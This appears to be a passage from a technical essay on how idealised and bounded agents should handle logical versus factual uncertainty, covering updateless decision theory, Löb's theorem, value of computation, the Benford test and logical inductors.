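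The answer depends on how Omega behaves. Suppose it visits a situation at random and copies the answer there to every other situation with the same Q. Copying then gives a 99% chance that every sheet is right and a 1% chance that every sheet is wrong. Without copying, it is certain that 99% of the sheets are right. On average, 99% of the sheets are right either way, but someone who dislikes risking everything at once will prefer not to copy, for the same reason that Garrabrant preferred the photon.

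The same puzzle works without mathematics. A coin sits in a sealed box, and a scanner that is right 99% of the time replaces the calculator. Omega then asks about the situation in which the coin landed the same way but the scanner displayed the other result. The agent should give the same answer as before. The puzzle therefore seems to depend on what Omega holds fixed between the two situations, not on whether it is a number or a coin.

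It is also hard to say why a proof should be so different from a display. An agent proves things with a brain or a processor, which occasionally makes mistakes. If a counterfactual version of the agent had reached the opposite conclusion by its own reasoning, the argument from the prior would again favour letting that version's sheet match its own answer.

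## Whether the two can be kept apart, and whether a ban is coherent

If a proof and a calculator's display both come from machines that sometimes err, an agent that updates on its computations but not on its observations needs a way to tell them apart. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between them, based on Quine's 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". The essay attacks the division of truths into those that hold because of what words mean and those that hold because of how the world is. Under that division, calculation reveals the first kind and observation the second.

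Quine had two main arguments against dividing truths into those that hold by meaning and those that depend on fact. "All bachelors are unmarried" is true by meaning only if "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man", so the division needs an account of sameness of meaning. The obvious account is that two expressions mean the same if swapping them never makes a true sentence false, even in sentences about what is necessarily true. But Quine thought this kind of necessity made sense only to someone who already understood truth by meaning, so the explanation is circular. He also argued that observations test beliefs together, not one at a time. When a prediction fails, at least one of the beliefs behind it has to change, but the failure doesn't determine which, and Quine thought even beliefs about mathematics and logic could be revised.

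Suppose an agent calculates that a digit is odd, and then three calculators display "even". It could decide that the calculators are faulty, that it misread the question, or that it made a mistake in its calculation. Its choice depends on how much it trusts the calculators, its reading of the question, and its own calculation, and it can't settle the matter by labelling one belief "logical".

The defender of the rule replied that an agent can follow it without a theory of meaning. The designer specifies a prior over universes, an observation channel and the agent's internal calculations. The agent then classifies whatever arrives through the channel as an observation and whatever it works out internally as a computation. Soto thought it unclear whether Quine's point causes practical problems, and was willing to assume that advanced agents would all classify information the same way.

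The reply works as engineering, but it makes the classification depend on how the agent is wired. If the agent rents a distant computer to calculate the digit, the result arrives through the observation channel, but if it installs the same chip in its own case, the result is a computation. In the counterfactual mugging with a digit, the agent would then pay Omega if the rented computer supplied the parity and refuse if its own chip did. A designer may accept this, but it is hard to see why the chip's location should determine whether the agent pays $100.

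The size of the policy is also a practical reason to draw a line somewhere. An updateless policy for 20 yes-or-no observations has about a million entries. Adding the results of 20 yes-or-no calculations as inputs raises that to about a trillion. One proposed design therefore runs a logical inductor for a while, then fixes a policy that depends on future observations but not on the inductor's later results.

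### Drawing the line by computing power

Another way to separate the two is to ask whether unlimited computing power would settle the question. It would settle the digit of pi but not the coin in the sealed box. Defenders of the unified view reply that the agent merely lacks a different tool in each case, computing power for the digit and a way to see inside the box for the coin. That's true, but the standard Bayesian theory assumes only that the agent has the first.

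The answer this test gives depends on what the agent already accepts. For the agent that knows the true physics and the exact starting state of its universe, unlimited computing power would settle the coin as well. A question can also need both computation and observation. One commenter imagined a safe that contains a fact about the world and opens with the answer to a mathematical problem. To learn the fact, the agent must solve the problem and then look inside.

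### Nesov's three kinds of uncertainty

Vladimir Nesov instead treats the worlds in an agent's model as a fixed collection and distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: about logical facts, about the state of the whole collection, and about the agent's location within it.

For example, an agent might consider 100 worlds, each with a sealed box and a perfect calculator. It has credence 0.5 that 90 of the boxes are full and credence 0.5 that 10 are.

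- The parity of a digit is a logical fact, so the calculators in all 100 worlds display the same answer.
- The number of full boxes is part of the state of the collection.
- Which of the 100 boxes is the agent's own is a question about its location.

If the agent opens its box and finds it full, it learns about its location, because it can't be in a world with an empty box. It also learns about the state, since its credence that 90 boxes are full rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Because one observation can be informative about both, Nesov sees no clear dividing line between observations that resemble the calculator and those that resemble the box. What the agent learns from an observation depends on the structure of the collection and the prior over it.

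Nesov thought logical uncertainty was more like uncertainty about the state than uncertainty about location. If an updateless agent only learns where it is from an observation, the value of its overall strategy stays the same. But a logical fact can change what all the worlds contain, and therefore the strategy's value. He didn't know how the agent should weigh its valuation before discovering such a fact against its valuation afterwards, though he leaned towards refusing to pay in the logical mugging.

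This makes it harder to justify a rule that singles out logical facts. The number of full boxes is an ordinary fact, and it also affects the strategy's value. For many decisions, the important distinction seems to be between facts about an agent's location and all other facts.

### Three different bans

Even with a workable boundary, "keep logical uncertainty out of the world model" could mean at least three things:

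- *A ban on open consequences.* Each hypothesis settles everything that follows from it. If a hypothesis is a program, it leaves no uncertainty about what that program prints.
- *A ban on logical variables.* The world model contains no variable that stands for a logical fact, such as the parity of a digit.
- *A total ban.* No part of the agent has a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a logical statement.

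An agent can obey one of these bans and break another. The agent in the earlier example broke the ban on open consequences when it used 1/10 as a placeholder for the next digit under the pi hypothesis, but it obeyed the ban on logical variables because it had no variable for a fact about pi. Infra-Bayesian physicalism breaks the ban on logical variables, since its hypotheses include tables of program outputs. UDT1 can obey the bans on open consequences and logical variables, but not the total ban, because its mathematical intuition module has to guess.

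### Two calculators and a hidden variable

The ban on logical variables runs into trouble with a pair of calculators. Each is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. An agent that gives each parity of an unknown digit a credence of 0.5 asks both of them for the answer. Before it looks, its credences should be:

| | Second shows "odd" | Second shows "even" |
|---|---|---|
| First shows "odd" | 0.4901 | 0.0099 |
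| First shows "even" | 0.0099 | 0.4901 |

The two displays agree if both calculators are right or both are wrong. Once the first shows "odd", the probability that the second does too is

$$0.99^2+0.01^2=0.9802$$

An agent that treated the displays as unrelated would still assign a probability of 0.5 and would refuse to pay $60 for a ticket worth $98.02.

The natural way to get 0.9802 is to include a hidden variable for the digit's parity that influences both displays. With only two calculators, the agent could store the four numbers in the table instead. But a full table for 20 calculators has more than a million entries, while a model with the hidden variable needs only the prior for the parity and the error rate. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a more general result. If an agent's credences about an endless series of such calculators don't depend on the order in which it consults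 them, those credences are exactly those of a model with some hidden variable. Here the variable has two values, and each calculator shows "odd" with probability 0.99 under one and 0.01 under the other.

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a case that defeats one possible defense of the ban, that this variable is factual because it concerns what working calculators display. A calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456, and the agent knows the exact initial state of each. In a standard causal graph, two events become independent once the agent knows everything that leads up to them, provided it hasn't observed any common effect, so the displays should be independent. But when the agent learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, it concludes that the one on Venus does too, before light could travel between them.

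If the two displays had copied a number from sealed envelopes, the unknown number in the envelopes would explain the correlation. Here the agent has no physical facts left to learn about the calculators. Its knowledge already determines what they will display, so its uncertainty about the displays is logical, whatever the variable is called. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs a node for the result of the calculation, with the displays as its effects. The agent can also use this node to handle errors in the usual way. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, each display is evidence about the node, and the agent will probably trust the majority.

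Inspecting a model for forbidden variables isn't enough either. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* points out that a powerful predictor of bit strings learns the digits of pi even if nobody tells it about arithmetic. A program that prints the digits of pi forever is shorter than one that prints them for a very long time and then switches to something else, so a predictor that favours short programs predicts that the digits will continue correctly. Its predictions therefore contain information about pi even if its designer included no variable for any fact about pi.

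The better defence of the ban is to let a separate reasoner represent the logical uncertainty that the world model is not allowed to contain. The world model contains one hypothesis, which describes two calculators with a 1% error rate. That hypothesis determines whether "odd" is the likely display or the unlikely one. The reasoner hasn't worked out which, so it gives each possibility a credence of 0.5 and calculates the table from those credences.

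This respects the ban and gives the right prediction before either calculator displays anything. But to raise its prediction for the second display from 0.5 to 0.9802, the reasoner has to treat the first display as evidence about mathematics and raise its credence that the digit is odd to 0.99. Nesov's protected inference does not allow this. If the reasoner relies only on its own calculations, its prediction stays at 0.5. The ban on logical variables is therefore coherent if it only restricts where the reasoner keeps the variable, but it makes predictions worse if it also stops the reasoner from learning what the variable would record.

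### What a calculation is worth

A limited agent also has to decide when to think. Suppose someone offers it an even-money bet of $100 on whether a digit is odd or even, and lets it choose its side. If the agent assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, the bet has an expected value of zero. If it can pay $10 to calculate the digit first, it is certain to win the $100, for a net gain of $90.

In Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and related work, the best computation to do next is the one with the highest value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of thinking. For a single calculation c,

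$$V(c)=\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the best choice after } c]-\text{value of the best choice now}-\text{cost of } c$$

If p is the agent's credence that the digit is odd, the best bet now is worth 100·|2p − 1|. Calculating first guarantees the $100, so

$$V(c)=200\,\min(p,\,1-p)-10$$

| Credence in "odd" | Best bet now | Value of calculating, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0 | $90 |
| 0.7 | $40 | $50 |
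| 0.9 | $80 | $10 |
| 0.95 | $90 | $0 |
| 1 | $100 | −$10 |

If the agent's credence is between 0.05 and 0.95, it should do the calculation. If its credence is 0 or 1, it sees the calculation as a waste of $10.

That is the right attitude for a logically omniscient agent, which already knows the parity. But a limited agent under the total ban must also choose a credence of 0 or 1 before it has calculated anything. If it becomes certain of "odd" for no good reason, it will bet on "odd", decline to check, and be right about half the time. Over many digits it will average no profit, while an agent that admits its uncertainty and calculates will average $90 a bet.

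In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, Liu gives two cases in which an agent shouldn't compute. In the first, the gain isn't worth the time, and in the second, the computation can't make a difference. An agent under the total ban thinks it is always in the second case. The chapter assumes that the agent knows the outcome of each action but not how good that outcome is. I. J. Good's chess player is in a similar position, and Liu tentatively connects the approach with Good's dynamic probabilities.

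The agent may also need credences about calculations it hasn't started. Suppose the $10 calculation has two stages that cost $5 each, and the first gives no information about the parity. The first stage is worth −$5 on its own, but the agent should still do it, because it makes the second stage possible and the two together are worth $90. To see this, the agent has to estimate what it will gain if it continues sensibly after each step.

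A defender of the total ban might leave the parity without any credence and add a fixed rule, such as "calculate whenever it costs no more than a tenth of the stake". This works for the digit but not for statements the agent has good reason to be confident about. If the bet is whether a random odd 1,024-bit number is composite, the agent can bet on "composite" and win 354 times out of 355. The rule would still require it to pay $10 for a primality test that adds only about 56 cents to its expected winnings.

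The agent could instead keep a record of its past bets, which is a factual matter. It might find that guessing has earned nothing on digits and nearly $100 a time on large random numbers. This record would help the agent bet well, but only because it shows that the agent's guesses about digits are right half the time and its guesses about large numbers are almost always right. An agent that acts on those frequencies has credences in logical statements, even if its designer calls them something else.

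The total ban therefore doesn't seem workable for a limited agent that has to decide when to think. Its defenders can fall back on designs like UDT1 and computation-aware Gaussian processes, where only the reasoner has logical credences. The reasoner must then give the planner both its current best answer and the expected gain from further work. If it reports only "the bet is worth $0", the agent may turn down the bet without noticing that spending $10 on further work would make it worth $90.

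### Hypotheses that contain the agent

The ban on open consequences looks the safest of the three, but it becomes awkward when a hypothesis is a program that includes the agent, because the agent's own action is then one of the consequences the hypothesis settles.

Demski and Garrabrant show that the choice between $5 and $10, which can mislead a logical inductor, can also mislead an agent that reasons by proof. The agent searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it proves that taking the $5 gets it more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. A proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0" would therefore make it take the $5.

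1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of this statement. It then takes the $5.
2. The first half of the statement is true, because taking the $5 does lead to 5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a conditional with a false first part is true.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement.

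An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and further thought won't help. Conditioning doesn't help either, because if the agent knows that it won't take the $10, the probability of any payoff given that it does is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

AIXI avoids this by treating its actions as inputs to each program rather than outputs, which works only for an agent outside its environment. UDT1's module supposes that the agent's program S returns a given output, even though the universe's code already determines what S returns. The hypothesis still has definite content, but the reasoner has to consider what would happen if one of the hypothesis's consequences were different.

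### The Benford test

A designer might try to make the ban on open consequences easy to satisfy by allowing only hypotheses that are quick to run. The agent could then always calculate what its hypotheses imply. To predict the result of a long computation, it would look for a fast program that had correctly predicted similar results, just as Solomonoff induction looks for short programs that fit the data.

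Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a minimum standard for such predictions. It uses a rapidly growing sequence of powers of 3. The first is 3³ = 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it, and nobody is ever likely to know its first digit.

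According to Benford's law, the leading digit of numbers in many naturally occurring collections is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The ordinary powers of 3 provably follow this law, so the sensible credence that one of the enormous powers starts with a 1 is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. An algorithm passes the Benford test if, within a set time limit, its credences for these statements converge to that value.

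A programmer could simply write 0.301 into the code, so the aim is to pass in a natural way that works for other sequences too. The algorithm has to notice how often similar statements are true and also check that no quick method does better. Garrabrant and colleagues define this second condition by asking whether the statements behave like tosses of a coin with bias p. Take any program W of length k(W) that quickly selects some of the statements, and let r be the proportion of true ones among the first m that it selects. The sequence is an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if, for some constant c and every such W and m,

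$$|r-p|<\frac{c\,k(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt m}$$

The right-hand side shrinks about as fast as it does for random coin tosses, so no quick selection can have a frequency that stays away from p. The *generalised* Benford test requires the right credence in the limit for every irreducible pattern. The powers of 3 plausibly form such a pattern, but nobody has proved it.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, gives an informal version of the test that uses the Ackermann numbers, which also grow extremely fast. When n is a power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is too, so it begins with a 1. The algorithm's credence that the number begins with a 1 should therefore approach 1 for those values of n and 0.301 for the rest.

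### Why the Solomonoff approach fails

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, June 2015) describes an attempt to pass the test by this method. The task is to predict the bits that a slow program E prints, where each bit is the answer to one numbered question.

1. Run E for as long as the time limit allows, to find its first few bits.
2. Draw a random program, with shorter ones more likely.
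3. Discard it if it can't reproduce all the known bits quickly enough, and draw again until one succeeds.
4. Use that program's answer to the current question, which is usually far beyond the bits found in step 1.

This is conditioning by trial and error, since only programs that fit the evidence survive step 3. Garrabrant expected it to work because a program with the wrong credence for the Benford statements should eventually lose to one with the right credence. On Solomonoff's weighting, if the wrong credence was 0.5 and correcting it takes 100 extra bits, the corrected program would overtake the original after about 850 statements.

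The problem is that a program survives only if all its answers are right, so it benefits from making its answers fit each other. *Concrete Failure of the Solomonoff Approach* (Garrabrant, 2015) constructs a case where this leads to the wrong credences. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2ⁿ steps to calculate. Anyone with less time can do no better than treat it as a coin that comes up 1 a third of the time. The answers that E gives are

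$$E(2k)=f(2k),\qquad E(2k+1)=f(2k+1)\ \text{XOR}\ f(10^k)$$

where XOR is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A predictor has k² steps for question k. It can't calculate the answer to an even-numbered question in that time, so its credence in a 1 should be 1/3. For an odd-numbered question, two unknown bits have to differ, so it should be 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

With k = 3, the two related questions are 7 and 1,000. (The argument concerns what happens in the long run, and these small numbers only illustrate it.)

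- The answer to question 7 is f(7) XOR f(1000). The predictor has 49 steps, but f(7) alone takes 128, so it has to guess and says 1 with probability 4/9.
- The answer to question 1,000 is f(1000). The predictor now has a million steps, which is enough for f(7) but nowhere near enough for f(1000).

If f(7) turns out to be 0, questions 7 and 1,000 must have the same answer. A program that said 1 for question 7 and now says 0 for question 1,000 is certain to be wrong about one of them, so step 3 will eventually eliminate it. The safest strategy is to repeat its earlier answer, so it will say 1 with probability 4/9. If f(7) is 1, the safest strategy is to give the opposite of its earlier answer, so it will say 1 with probability 5/9. Neither is the correct probability, which is 1/3.

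When f(7) is 0, a program that copies its earlier answer gets both questions right with probability 14/27, while one that guesses afresh with the correct probability of 1/3 does so with probability 8/27. The copier is therefore 1.75 times as likely to survive, or slightly more when f(7) is 1. After ten such pairs of questions, it is at least 269 times as likely to survive. The well-calibrated program's share of the weight goes to zero, and the agent ends up paying $44 or $56 for a $100 ticket worth $33.

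The first answer came from ignorance of f(7), so it contains no information about f(1000) and shouldn't affect the later credence. An agent that had merely been unsure about question 7 could revise that credence once it knew f(7), but a program in this scheme can't, because its earlier answer is already one of its consequences and the program is accepted or rejected on all of them together.

After a commenter found a gap in his first example, Garrabrant repaired it by restricting the questions to two types. He did not prove that the method fails when the questions include every sentence of mathematics. He believed that any method that scores programs by their correct answers and samples them by score and simplicity must fail, but he hadn't proved that either.

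### An algorithm that passes

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that passes the generalised test. It drops the idea of one program that answers every question. To judge a candidate credence P for a statement, it lets a quick program X propose a class of similar statements, and another quick program Y challenge this by picking out a second class. Both classes must include the statement in question. Let K(X) and K(Y) be the lengths of the programs, Q the number of statements in both classes that the algorithm has been able to check, and F the proportion of those that are true. The penalty for P is

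$$B=\max\left(K(X),\ \frac{|F-P|\sqrt{Q}}{K(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right)$$

The algorithm chooses the P whose penalty is lowest when Y is the most damaging challenge and X is the best response to Y. A credence gets a low penalty if it matches the frequency in some simply described class and no simple challenge reveals a different frequency.

When n is a power of 10, a P of 0.301 for the statement about the nth Ackermann number matches the frequency of true statements across all n. But Y can pick out the powers of 10, where every statement is true, so the penalty for 0.301 keeps growing as the algorithm checks more cases, and the algorithm moves P to 1. It doesn't repeat the mistake about question 1,000 because it compares its credences with frequencies among checked statements, not with its own earlier guesses.

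The guarantee holds only in the limit. The algorithm learns from statements it has checked, and no physical computer will ever check the first digits of many such enormous numbers. Its credences also need not be coherent as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could pass the test and also converge to coherent credences in every sentence, including undecidable ones. Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, do both.

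Defenders of the separate world model can fairly say that none of this counts against their view. Solomonoff induction with unlimited computing power would run E and get every answer right. The failure arises when a designer uses a cut-down version of the same method to guess what E will print. The world model can contain E as a hypothesis with definite consequences, and the reasoner can guess those consequences by another method, such as the algorithm that passes the test.

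That defence seems right, but it removes much of the support that the ideal theory was supposed to give to a practical one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* makes a similar point about two standard replies to critics. Critics who say the choice of prior is arbitrary are told that different Solomonoff priors converge with enough data, and critics who say the prior is uncomputable are told that computable approximations exist. But the approximations don't always converge, so the second reply undermines the first.

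### What has to pass between the model and the reasoner

Suppose the world model satisfies the bans on open consequences and logical variables, and a separate reasoner holds whatever logical credences the agent needs. The two have to exchange more than a separate probability for each event. In the two-calculator example, if the reasoner provided only a probability of 0.5 that each display shows "odd", a planner that treated the displays as independent would assign a probability of 0.25 to both showing "odd". The correct value is 0.4901, so the reasoner also has to provide information about how the displays are related.

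Information also has to flow in both directions. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 that both calculators are 99% reliable and 0.5 that both display random answers. Both then show "odd". Reliable calculators agree 98% of the time and random ones only half the time, so the agent's credence that they are reliable, a factual matter, rises to 0.66. Its credence that the digit is odd, a logical matter, rises to 0.83.

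Now the reasoner finishes its own calculation, and the digit is even. Two reliable calculators would both wrongly show "odd" only once in 10,000 times, whereas two random ones would do so a quarter of the time. The agent's credence that the calculators are reliable should therefore fall from 0.66 to about 0.0004. If the world model had stored only the 0.66 and the reasoner only the 0.83, the agent could not work this out, because the connection between the two questions can't be recovered from those two numbers.

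To solve this without putting the digit into its world model, an agent can repeat the inference from its stored prior and observations, as it did after the bug in its calculation of pi. But until the reasoner settles the digit's parity, it needs joint credences over the digit and the reliability of the calculators. These credences amount to a joint model, even if the agent discards them after each use. The separation still protects the prior from bad guesses, but the designer has to specify how logical and factual uncertainty combine.

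The agent must also keep track of how it learned each fact, because this affects what it should suppose when it considers its options. Imagine that a predictor has simulated the agent to find out whether it will pay a fee. A screen then compares two bits and reports that they match. The first bit is the prediction, which is 1 if the agent pays, and the second is the parity of a digit of pi, which is 1 if the digit is odd.

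If the agent stores "the prediction equals the parity" as a logical fact, then supposing that it pays implies that the prediction is 1 and the digit is odd, and supposing that it refuses implies that the digit is even. The agent would then think, absurdly, that it could win a bet on pi by choosing whether to pay.

One suggestion from discussions of Yudkowsky's theory is to put all the mathematical uncertainty in one place and build the physical uncertainty on top of it. The screen is then a physical effect of both bits. If the agent supposes that it refuses, the prediction and the screen change, but the digit of pi doesn't. This requires a special rule for mathematical knowledge that the agent gained by observing an effect of its own decision. When the agent compares its options, it has to leave such knowledge among its physical observations instead of moving it to its store of logical facts.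 The person who proposed this rule hoped it was a special case of something more elegant, but had no more general rule to offer.
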